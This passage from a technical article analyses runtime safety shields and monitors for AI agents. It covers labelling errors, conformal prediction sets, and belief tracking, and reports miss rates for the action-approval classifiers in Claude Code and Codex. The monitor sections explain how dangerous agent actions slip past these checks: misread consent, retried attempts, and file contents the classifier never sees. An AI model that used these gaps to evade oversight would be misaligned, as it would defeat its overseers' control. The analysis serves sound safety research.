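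Suppose that 20 per cent of runs end in an unsafe state, and the classifier that computes the predicates misses the unsafe state in half of them. The chain is learned from the classifier's output, so its estimate of the risk approaches 10 per cent. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the classifier reports an unsafe state, not of how often one occurs.

The experiments used too few recorded runs to establish even the guarantee for the transition probabilities. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues deliberately used 30 per task to test whether the monitor is useful without certification. It was useful in that it reduced unsafe behaviour, but the robot also completed fewer tasks. Without the monitor, the robot behaved unsafely in 41 per cent of cases and completed 59 per cent of its tasks. When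 ProbGuard warned the robot through its prompt, those figures fell to 14 and 48 per cent. The strictest version, which stopped the robot, reduced them to 2.6 and 10 per cent.

ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) instead attaches probabilities to the rules and arranges them in what its developers call probabilistic rule circuits. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses Markov logic networks to estimate how relevant each rule is. These networks give each rule a weight, and a possible state of affairs is more probable the greater the total weight of the rules it satisfies.

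Suppose there is a single rule, with weight 3, that sending an outside e-mail after reading a confidential file is unsafe. If both events have occurred, "unsafe" satisfies the rule and "safe" breaks it. The odds of "unsafe" are then e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of 95 per cent. This figure comes from the weight and is not the share of such e-mails that turned out to be harmful. If the classifier has mislabelled the confidential file as public, the rule's condition is not met, so both verdicts satisfy the rule and the probability drops to 50 per cent. The probability therefore measures how strongly the weighted rules support a verdict given the labels, not whether the labels are correct.

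### From accuracy to misses

If the proof leaves labelling to a separate figure, that figure has to be the right one. Alamdari and colleagues report the accuracy of six models as labellers:

| Labeller | Truck deliveries | Cooking | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
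| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In the truck environment, the smallest model does about as well as the largest, so the obstacle is probably the task or the description of the propositions rather than model size. TRAC still scored higher than the judges even though more than one label in five was wrong, so many of the wrong labels cannot have affected a verdict.

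At 98 per cent accuracy, with one label per step and a constant error rate, the per-step formula gives a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, chance that a run of 100 steps has no wrong label. The theorem assumes perfect labels, so it does not apply to the other 87 per cent of runs. At 99 per cent accuracy, it does not apply to 63 per cent of them. At the truck environment's 78 per cent, 92 per cent of runs have a wrong label within ten steps.

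These numbers overestimate violations, because only harmful errors can cause a miss. We can therefore relax the condition "every label is correct" to "no label is harmfully wrong", but average accuracy does not measure how often the relaxed condition holds. Suppose the office agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are confidential reads or outside e-mails, and the classifier mislabels 20 of the 1,000. Its accuracy is 98 per cent whether all 20 mistakes fall among the 950 harmless actions, where none is a harmful error, or among the other 50, where they affect 40 per cent of the actions that matter. Depending on where the mistakes fall, the bound for a run of 100 steps can be anything from 0 to 87 per cent.

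### Miss rates in deployed products

Some developers publish miss rates for classifiers that approve or block an agent's actions. These classify the same kind of free text as a learned abstraction function does, but they are not strictly abstraction functions because they return a decision instead of a symbol.

One example is the *auto mode* of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides, in the user's place, whether to allow each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones from real sessions. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent.

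If one action in a thousand is dangerous (an assumed figure), a classifier with these final rates is right 99.6 per cent of the time, while one that approves every action is right 99.9 per cent. The second classifier therefore has the higher average accuracy, even though it misses every dangerous action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from later tests. Together, the two posts give quite different miss rates for one product:

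| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from employees' real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands inserted into paid testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | not stated | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the first two rows describe the same version, and one miss rate is three times the other. A miss rate depends on the set of actions tested as well as on the classifier. Anthropic warns against taking the 7 per cent as the rate on real traffic.

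The 17 per cent miss rate is the closest to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the classifier misses 17 per cent of those, the chance of a miss at each step is 0.00017. That gives a chance of at least one miss of about 1.7 per cent over 100 steps and 16 per cent over 1,000. Repeated attempts raise the chance. Claude Code stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row. If an agent tried three versions of one dangerous action, and each had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one got through would be 43 per cent.

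In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In a shield, consent would be a separate symbol, like *approval_given* in the invoice rule, and the harmful error would be reporting consent that the user hadn't given. A separate error rate for each symbol would reveal this error, which a single overall rate hides.

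A classifier with an 11 per cent miss rate may still be much better than the human approval it replaces. In the study, paid testers saw the same dangerous commands in approval prompts and blocked 13.6 per cent of them. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

A published miss rate also applies only to actions that reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files without running the classifier, and the classifier's input for later actions leaves out what those files contained. That may be sensible for programming, but a shield for the office rule could not work this way, because it would have no information about whether an unmarked spreadsheet held salaries.

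Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar check called Auto-review, which examines only actions that ask to leave a restricted environment. OpenAI reports that, in a sample of internal use from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of those requests and 99.93 per cent of all actions went through. If everything inside the restricted environment passes automatically, these figures imply that Auto-review examines about 8 per cent of actions. Both figures measure convenience, not how many of the approved actions were dangerous. In *Auto-review*, OpenAI calls the check "not a deterministic security guarantee".

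### Auditing the assumption

Defenders of the first position can accept all of this and reply that a conditional guarantee makes its condition explicit, so other people can check it. If a model judges the whole log and gets it wrong, the error could come from any part of its judgment. With TRAC and perfect tracking, a wrong verdict must come from a wrong label or a badly written rule. The developer can also replace the classifier without redoing the proof, so every improvement in labelling benefits the whole system.

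The rule also needs checking, because if it is mistranslated, perfect labels only ensure that the agent obeys the wrong rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, and identifies writing formal specifications as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review found that runtime monitoring is the most mature approach, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. It rates the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of its nine main claims, so none of these figures is strong evidence on its own.

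TRAC makes one kind of audit quick. It keeps a record, called a *witness*, of the steps at which the formula changed, with the text and labels at each one. For a reported leak in the office, the witness contains two steps, the confidential read and the outside e-mail. An auditor can read both in a minute and decide whether the labels were right.

Such an audit finds false alarms but not most misses. If the labeller mislabels the payroll file as public, the formula does not change and the step never enters the witness. The later e-mail to a supplier does not enter it either, because it is harmless under the unchanged formula. To find these errors, an auditor has to check labels from steps where nothing seemed to happen. At the earlier example's rate of 0.001 harmful errors per step, an auditor picking steps at random has to check about a thousand labels to find one.

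## Second position: give the shield a set of possible symbols

Most classifiers compute a probability for every symbol and then report only the most likely one. If the classifier gives a spreadsheet 61 per cent for *read_public* and 34 per cent for *read_confidential*, the shield receives *read_public*, just as it would at 99 per cent. The second position is that the shield should receive every plausible symbol and permit an action only if it would be safe under all of them. This also works for shell commands that have no single cautious label.

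The classifier's probabilities alone cannot determine which symbols are plausible, because a neural network can assign 99 per cent probability to a wrong answer. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to correct for this and turns the classifier's output into a *prediction set* of symbols. Engineers choose the set's *coverage*, the probability that it contains the true symbol.

### Split conformal prediction

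Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, called split conformal prediction. For the office agent it works as follows:

1. Collect n actions that the classifier did not see in training, and have people give each one its true symbol. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each action a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true symbol. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
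3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new action, put every symbol into the set whose probability p satisfies 1 − p ≤ q̂.

Suppose the engineers label 20 actions and get these scores:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.43, 0.54, 0.70, 0.91

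For 90 per cent coverage, α is 0.1 and k = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19. The nineteenth score is 0.70, so each set contains every symbol with a probability of at least 0.30. The spreadsheet gets the set {*read_public*, *read_confidential*}. A payroll file that the classifier rates *read_confidential* at 97 per cent gets only that symbol.

The eighteenth score might seem the natural choice, since 18 is 90 per cent of 20, but the proof of coverage shows why it is too low. Assume that the 20 calibration actions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when someone shuffles their order, and that no two scores are equal. The new action's score, computed with its true symbol, is then equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. It is at or below the k-th calibration score in k of these 21 cases. Since the set contains the true symbol exactly when that score is at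 most q̂,

P(true symbol in the set) = k / (n + 1) = 19/21 ≈ 0.905.

With the eighteenth score, the result would be 18/21, or only 86 per cent.

The proof uses no facts about the classifier, so a bad classifier makes the sets less useful without reducing their coverage. The proof would hold even if the classifier produced random numbers, though the sets would be large and random. The method also leaves little safety margin. When all scores are distinct, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so with a large calibration set, a 90 per cent set omits the true symbol about one time in ten.

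Higher coverage needs more data. At 95 per cent, k is 20, the threshold rises to 0.91, and a symbol needs a probability of only 0.09 to enter the set. At 99 per cent, k is 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all five symbols. A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 99 for a coverage of 99 per cent.

The 90.5 per cent figure is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Once they have drawn one, the coverage is fixed but unknown. With 20 examples, there is about a 7 per cent chance that it is below 80 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 examples, which typically puts the coverage between 88 and 92 per cent.

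### Permitting what is safe for every member

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* combines prediction sets with a perfect-label shield. The classifier there labels states rather than actions. Let Δ(s) be the set of actions that the perfect-label shield permits in state s. For a prediction set C, the conformal shield permits

{ a : a ∈ Δ(s) for every s in C }.

If C contains the true state, the perfect-label shield would also permit every action in this set, so the agent can pick any of them.

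The set of allowed actions can also be empty. In the paper's taxiing model, an aircraft near the left edge that points left has to turn right to stay on the taxiway. If it already points right, turning further right counts as a failure. When the prediction set for a camera image contains both headings, no action is safe for both and the run gets stuck, even though each state has a safe action.

For the office agent, the prediction set contains possible symbols of the proposed action. Uncertainty about the symbol also makes the automaton's state uncertain. After the spreadsheet, the state could be *clean* or *tainted*, so the shield tracks all possible states, starting with only *clean*. At each step, it permits the action only if the automaton permits every symbol in the set from every possible state. The new possible states are those that these symbols lead to from the current ones. If the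 shield blocks the action, the possible states stay the same.

| Step | Action | Prediction set | Possible states before | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the spreadsheet | *read_public*, *read_confidential* | *clean* | permits |
| 2 | e-mails a colleague | *send_internal* | *clean*, *tainted* | permits |
| 3 | e-mails a supplier | *send_external* | *clean*, *tainted* | blocks |
| 4 | runs a script | *send_internal*, *send_external* | *clean*, *tainted* | blocks |
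| 5 | reads the payroll file | *read_confidential* | *clean*, *tainted* | permits |

Given only the most likely symbol, the shield would have stayed in *clean* and let the e-mail through at step 3. If the spreadsheet holds salaries, using the set has prevented a leak. If it is a public price list, the shield has blocked a legitimate e-mail and will keep blocking others until the run ends.

Under the rule against leaks, *tainted* is always the stricter state, so the shield could keep only that state whenever both are possible. This doesn't work for every rule, but if the shield keeps all possible states, nobody has to work out which error is the cautious one. In the invoice example, a manager's message "looks fine, will check tomorrow" might get the set {*approval_given*, *other*}. The possible states are then "approved" and "not approved", and the shield blocks the payment until a clearer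 message arrives.

If every set so far has contained the true symbol, then by induction the true automaton state is among the possible states, and the shield blocks everything the perfect-label shield would have blocked. A miss can therefore happen only if at least one set has omitted the true symbol. If the probability of an omission is at most α at each step, then by the union bound the probability of a miss in a run of H steps is at most Hα. At 95 per cent coverage (α = 0.05), this bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 steps. To get a bound of 1 per cent over 100 steps, α has to be 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples.

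If programmers overlook the case of an empty prediction set, the shield can let an unsafe action through. For example, when the classifier gives the five symbols 28, 26, 24, 12 and 10 per cent, none reaches the required 30 per cent and the set is empty. The shield checks that the automaton permits every symbol in the set, and an empty set passes this check automatically. The simplest repair is to replace an empty set with the set of all five symbols. This cannot reduce coverage, because enlarging a set never removes the true symbol.

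### The taxiing experiment

The paper tests the conformal shield on a simulated version of the taxiing aircraft, using a small wheeled robot with a camera in place of the aircraft. The researchers placed the robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway and collected 5,500 images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They used 60 per cent of the images to train the neural network, 10 for validation, 15 for calibration and 15 for testing.

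The network assigns each image to one of 15 states, which combine five distances from the centre line with three headings. The agent can go straight, left or right. The aircraft takes the chosen action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes one of the other two, as it might in wind. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

The evaluation covers coverages of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 and shield risk thresholds λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For each setting, it gives the chances of failing, getting stuck and finishing in runs of 1 to 30 steps for an agent that picks the worst permitted action, one that picks at random, and one that picks the safest.

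Higher coverage reduced failures but increased the number of stuck runs, because it produces larger sets of states, and fewer actions are safe in every state of a larger set. Part of the reduction in failures comes from the stuck runs, since an aircraft that has stopped cannot leave the taxiway. A baseline that gives the perfect-label shield the network's single best guess generally failed more often, but it never got stuck, because its shield permits at least one action in every state.

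At 0.95 coverage, few runs got stuck, and the conformal shield finished more runs than the baseline. Making the shield stricter at this coverage cut failures further and caused only a few more stuck runs. At 0.99 and 0.995, the aircraft was very likely to get stuck and finished fewer runs than the baseline. The lowest coverage was therefore the most useful. The paper suggests that a stuck aircraft could take another image, stop or call a person, but does not model these options. If a second image usually resolved the doubt, the higher coverages might work much better.

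To calculate the probabilities of failure and success, the researchers first counted how often the network produced each prediction set for each true state on the test images. They then gave a table of these counts, rather than any images, to PRISM, a program that computes exact probabilities for probabilistic models. The calculation takes at most about 1.5 seconds for 30 steps, but the table comes from only 825 test images, or about 55 per state. At a coverage of 0.995, one would expect about four of the 825 sets to omit the true state. The table would then show no omissions for most states, so PRISM would give omission a probability of zero there. The calculation also assumes that each step's image is drawn independently, but an oil stain that confuses the network in one image will probably still be in view in the next.

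Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with one that tracks probabilities over the hidden state, using the same trained network.

### The guarantee that is missing

The conformal shield is meant to provide a *local* guarantee that, at each step, the permitted action has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α. This assumes that perception is perfect from then on and that the agent behaves as safely as possible. Even if the guarantee held, it would be optimistic, because perception does not become perfect after one step.

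The paper does not prove the "local safety" guarantee mentioned in its abstract. The proof would be easy if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees, but the distributions differ because the calibration data came from an unshielded aircraft. A shield that keeps the aircraft away from the edges changes how often each state occurs, so the calibration images and the new ones are not exchangeable.

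The researchers suggest building a first shield from the original data, running the shielded aircraft in simulation, calibrating again on the new images, and repeating. But each new calibration changes the sets, which changes the shield's decisions and therefore the states the aircraft visits, and nobody has shown that the process converges. The paper leaves this to future work, along with a *global* guarantee for whole runs.

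### Coverage is an average

Even with perfectly representative data, coverage has the same weakness as average accuracy. If an office agent proposes 1,000 actions and ten are dangerous, 99 per cent coverage allows the set to omit the correct symbol for ten actions on average, and these may all be dangerous ones.

If a share d of all actions is dangerous, an average error rate of α allows an error rate of up to α/d on dangerous actions, or 100 per cent if that is smaller. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 per cent on the ten dangerous actions this way, the engineers would have to set α to 0.0001.

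The method itself makes such a concentration more likely, because common actions determine the threshold. Suppose the score of 0.91 in the earlier list belongs to the most important of the 20 calibration actions, the only outside e-mail. For 90 per cent coverage the threshold is 0.70, so a similar e-mail would get a set without *send_external*.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*. Overall coverage was 89.8 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent. But when the picture showed a water jug, the set contained "water jug" only 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.2 per cent for flamingos. They compare this to a doctor's system that reliably lists harmless conditions but never lists a brain haemorrhage, which can have excellent average coverage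 because haemorrhages are rare.

A different score can make coverage more even across classes. One such score adds up the predicted probabilities, starting with the most likely class, until it reaches the true one. On ImageNet, this halved the average gap between a class's coverage and the target, from 5.2 to 2.6 percentage points, but the average set grew from 1.9 classes to 26. This score also doesn't guarantee coverage for any single class.

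### Coverage for each symbol

The direct remedy is to calibrate each symbol separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, calls the result label-conditional coverage. For every symbol y,

P(y is in the set, given that y is the true symbol) ≥ 1 − α.

The engineers compute a separate threshold for each symbol, using only the calibration actions that truly have it. Nobody knows the true symbol of a new action, so the program compares the score of each of the five symbols with that symbol's threshold. The earlier proof then applies within each symbol.

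This guarantee does not depend on how often each symbol occurs. If the office agent starts sending twice as many outside e-mails, average coverage may change, but coverage of *send_external* stays the same as long as the e-mails themselves look as they did before.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies the same idea to a robot that must not spill a bottle. A learned model predicts the probability of a spill for each short sequence of actions. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the shield switches to a fallback controller. The researchers set the threshold using only sequences that had actually caused a spill. If later spills are exchangeable with these, the shield accepts any given spill-causing sequence with probability at most α. This bounds the miss rate, which average coverage does not do.

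Calibrating each symbol separately requires at least 1/α − 1 examples of every symbol. For 99 per cent coverage, this means 99 examples of *send_external*. If outside e-mails make up 1 per cent of the agent's actions, engineers who label actions at random need about 9,900 labels to find them. Tightening the average guarantee instead would take about as many labels, since an α of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 examples, and it would enlarge the sets for all symbols. Separate calibration needs fewer labels only if the engineers can look for outside e-mails directly, for example in the mail server's records. The e-mails they find must then resemble those the agent will send, including any it sends by script.

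A symbol with too few examples is included in every set. If *send_external* has too few, the shield blocks every action once *tainted* is a possible state, even actions whose true symbol is *other*. Adding a "wait" action that ordinary code recognises would give the agent a permitted action, but one of little use. If *read_confidential* has too few examples, *tainted* becomes possible after the first permitted action, and the shield blocks all e-mails to outside recipients from then on.

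Ding and colleagues show how quickly the sets grow when data are short. These are the average set sizes for a target of 90 per cent, with the simple score described above:

| Calibration images per class, on average | ImageNet, one threshold | ImageNet, separate thresholds | iNaturalist, one threshold | iNaturalist, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 354 | 3.1 | 469 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 23 | 3.1 | 364 |
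| 50 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 75 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 55 |

iNaturalist is a collection of pictures of plants and animals, sorted here into 663 classes of very unequal size. At an average of 75 images per class, its rare classes still have too few, and those with fewer than nine enter every set. Even with enough images for a finite threshold, the coverage of a single class can be far off. With ten examples and a target of 90 per cent, there is an 11 per cent chance that it is below 80 per cent.

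Ding and colleagues group classes with similar scores and give each group one threshold. The average set had at most 2.7 classes on ImageNet and 3.8 on iNaturalist, and each class's coverage was on average closer to the target than with a single threshold. The guarantee then holds for each group, but for a single class only to the extent that the scores within its group have similar distributions. This weaker guarantee is reasonable with hundreds of species, but with only five symbols, two of them dangerous, collecting the extra examples is probably better.

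Engineers can also reduce the data the office shield needs by merging *read_public*, *send_internal* and *other* into one class before calibrating, because its automaton treats them alike. A set that contains all three makes the shield no stricter than a set that contains only one. Average set size is therefore a poor measure of how much stricter the sets make the shield. A better measure is how often *send_external* or *read_confidential* enters the set of a harmless action. Raising the coverage of these two symbols makes this happen more often, so there is still a tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

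Calibrating separately for each state would also help with the missing guarantee for the taxiing aircraft. In the paper's model, the image depends only on the true state, so visiting some states more often would not change the coverage within any of them. The 825 calibration images average about 55 per state, which is enough for 95 per cent coverage. Coverage of 99 per cent would require at least 99 images per state, or 1,485 in all, and 99.5 per cent would require at least 2,985 in all.

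A worst-case agent could still seek out the states whose coverage turned out low by chance. Each of the 15 states also spans a range of positions, so coverage within two neighboring states falls if the network does badly near their border and the shielded aircraft spends most of its time there.

Differences of this kind can also exist within any class. Coverage of 99 per cent for *send_external* is an average over typed e-mails, scheduled messages and uploads by script. If uploads make up 1 per cent of these, the sets may omit the true symbol for every upload and still reach that average. Engineers can calibrate uploads separately, which takes another 99 examples, but coverage may then differ between kinds of upload. Ding and colleagues point out that this cannot continue down to single inputs, because no method can guarantee coverage for each one without further assumptions about the data.

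## Third position: estimate the error rates and track what is hidden

In a prediction set, a symbol that barely reaches the threshold restricts the shield as much as the classifier's first choice does. The third position keeps the probabilities and treats the classifier as a noisy sensor. Engineers measure how often the classifier gives each label for each true symbol. The shield then uses these rates and the labels so far to calculate how probable each hidden state is.

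### Rates that do not depend on the mix

Suppose the classifier labels 98 per cent of outside e-mails *send_external*, and also gives that label to 1 per cent of all other actions. If outside e-mails make up 1 per cent of the agent's actions, only about half of the actions labelled *send_external* are outside e-mails. If outside e-mails rise to 5 per cent of its actions and the classifier's two rates stay the same, that share rises to 84 per cent.

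This is the best argument for the third position. Like coverage calibrated separately for each symbol, the error rates survive a change in how often each symbol occurs. The condition is that, for every label i and true symbol j,

P(label i | true symbol j) is the same in the calibration data and in use.

Statisticians call this the label shift assumption. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses it to compute confidence regions for how much the mix of true classes has changed. The assumption also appears in work on language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on the true label, and lets the mix of true labels differ between calibration and test data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a competing method but calls this robustness to changes in the mix "a genuine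 advantage".

When the error rates are stable, engineers can estimate the new mix of actions without new true labels. If x is the unknown share of outside e-mails, the classifier should give the label *send_external* to a share 0.98x + 0.01(1 − x) of all actions. If it gives that label to 3 per cent of actions, x is 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1 per cent.

### A table in place of the network

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often a classifier gave each possible answer. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) used one to calculate the probability that a whole system satisfies a formal rule. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to TaxiNet, the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft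 on the centre line of a taxiway. They replaced the camera and network in their model with a random component that takes the aircraft's true position and returns each possible estimate with its measured frequency, so the size of the network does not affect the analysis.

These are their counts for the aircraft's heading, from 11,108 images:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
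|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but 96 per cent of the time for left headings and only 52 per cent for right ones. The PRISM software took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway within 30 steps, using tables of such rates and a small model of the controller and the aircraft's movement.

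Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82 per cent of images pass, and on these the accuracy for right headings rises to 63 per cent. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten failures in a row. In the model, the probability of ten failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, which is too optimistic because the model again treats the images as independent. An office agent can't retry in this way, because opening the same file again produces the same text.

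The zero in the table is also doubtful. The network never misclassified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the final result to allow for sampling error, but they left out every transition with a count of zero. The calculation also exceeded its two-hour limit for runs longer than four steps.

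### Intervals from a limited number of labels

The shield of Scarbro and Mangal represents uncertainty in the table by giving each entry a Clopper–Pearson interval instead of a single rate. Suppose n calibration actions have a given true symbol and k of them received a given label. The upper end of the interval is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer such labels is α/2, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or more is α/2. (When k is 0 the lower end is 0, and when k is n the upper end is 1.) Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than common approximations, but they contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, while the approximations can fall short of it, especially for rates near zero.

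If the office classifier labels 4 of 200 confidential files *read_public*, the measured error rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.5 to 5.0 per cent. For the zero in the taxiing table, the interval is 0 to 0.18 per cent.

The office table has 25 entries. If each interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing its true rate, the chances add up to 125 per cent, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole table. Reducing each chance to 0.2 per cent brings the total down to 5 per cent, so all 25 intervals contain their true rates with a probability of at least 95 per cent. However, the interval for misread confidential files then widens to 0.2–7.2 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal call this overall confidence λ, a letter that other papers use for an unrelated risk threshold.

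They also present the intervals as some protection against rates that change after deployment. This protection is accidental, because the intervals narrow as the amount of data grows, so engineers with more data would have less protection. With 400 errors in 20,000 files, the 95 per cent interval runs only from 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. A later rise to 4 per cent would lie outside this interval but inside the one from 200 files.

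### Updating a set of beliefs

A belief gives a probability to each possible hidden state. Because the error rates are known only as intervals, the shield has to keep a whole set of beliefs. The paper illustrates the update with two abstract states, which we can read as "the file is public" and "the file is confidential". Before the classifier labels the file, the probability that it is public lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The calibration data give these intervals:

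| True content | Labelled *read_public* | Labelled *read_confidential* |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Confidential | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The rates in each row must add up to 1, which narrows the first column. A public file gets the label *read_public* with a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9, and a confidential file gets it with a probability w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Now the classifier returns *read_public*. If b was the probability that the file is public, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

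b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂).

The lowest value is 0.28/0.52 = 7/13, or about 0.54, when b = 0.4, w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.4. The highest is 0.54/0.62 = 27/31, or about 0.87, when b = 0.6, w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.2.

Suppose the agent next wants to e-mail a supplier, which is safe only if the file is public. The shield compares the lowest value, 7/13, with a threshold β. It permits the e-mail at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would get 0.73 and permit the e-mail at both thresholds.

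With more states and a longer run, the update has four steps:

1. Use the known model of the environment to calculate where the last action may have led.
2. Multiply the probability of each state by the rate at which that state produces the label received.
3. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Find the lowest and highest probability of each state over all beliefs in the old set and all rates in the intervals.

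The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The shield therefore keeps only the bounds from step 4, which describe a larger and simpler set. It finds each bound with a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Steps 2 and 3 are not linear, because one multiplies two unknown quantities and the other divides by an unknown total. The method replaces the product with linear inequalities that hold for every possible product, and removes the division by rescaling the variables. These changes can add beliefs to the set but never remove any, so they can only make the shield stricter.

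The shield permits an action if the perfect-label shield would permit it with probability at least β under every belief in the set. Scarbro and Mangal estimated how much the simplification loosens the bounds in the taxiing task by comparing them with a large sample of reachable beliefs. At each step, the lowest probability in the simplified set was on average about 0.05 to 0.15 below the lowest in the sample.

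### A probability about a probability

The guarantee for a whole run needs one more number. Let γ be the lowest probability of staying in a designated set of safe states when the agent takes an action that the perfect-label shield permits there. If the run starts in that set and the agent takes only actions that the new shield permits, then

P( P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ) ≥ λ.

The outer probability is over the calibration data, and the inner one is over the run. If engineers repeatedly collected calibration data and built a shield each time, at least a fraction λ of the shields would keep a run of H steps safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. The engineers cannot tell whether their own shield is one of these.

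At each step, there is a probability of at least β that the action is one the perfect-label shield would permit, and a probability of at least γ that such an action keeps the system safe. Multiplying these over H steps gives a lower bound of (βγ)ᴴ on the probability that the system stays safe throughout. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound is about 36 per cent for 20 steps and 0.6 per cent for 100. With γ still 1, guaranteeing 99 per cent over 100 steps would require a β of about 0.9999.

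As with labelling errors, multiplying requires a stronger condition than adding. The shield calculates the 0.95 given the labels so far, but multiplying requires it to hold given that the run has been safe so far. This is not a problem for the office rule if the perfect-label shield permits nothing in *violated*, because any probability of an earlier leak then only lowers the calculated figure. If a system can leave the safe set and return, multiplying needs a further argument, which the published proof does not supply.

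The experiments show how far the guarantee lies below what happened:

| Task | β | Steps | Guaranteed safe | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.85 | 20 | 3.9% | 57% |
| Taxiing | 0.90 | 20 | 12% | 75% |
| Taxiing | 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 66% |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 25 | 7.2% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 25 | 28% | 94% |

The last column includes runs that got stuck. In the final row, 81 per cent of all runs got stuck, so the shield achieved most of that safety by stopping the agent. The stricter threshold also did worse than the 0.90 threshold in the taxiing task. The difference may be due to chance, since each figure comes from 200 runs and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

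### Four tasks and a more cautious shield

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four tasks. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid of 49 squares and gets only three different readings. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a cart. In Refuel, it crosses a grid with limited fuel, and the readings hide an imminent crash and an empty tank. The fourth is the taxiing task, with error rates from the real TaxiNet images. A trained neural network proposed the actions, and when the shield blocked one, the agent took a random permitted action.

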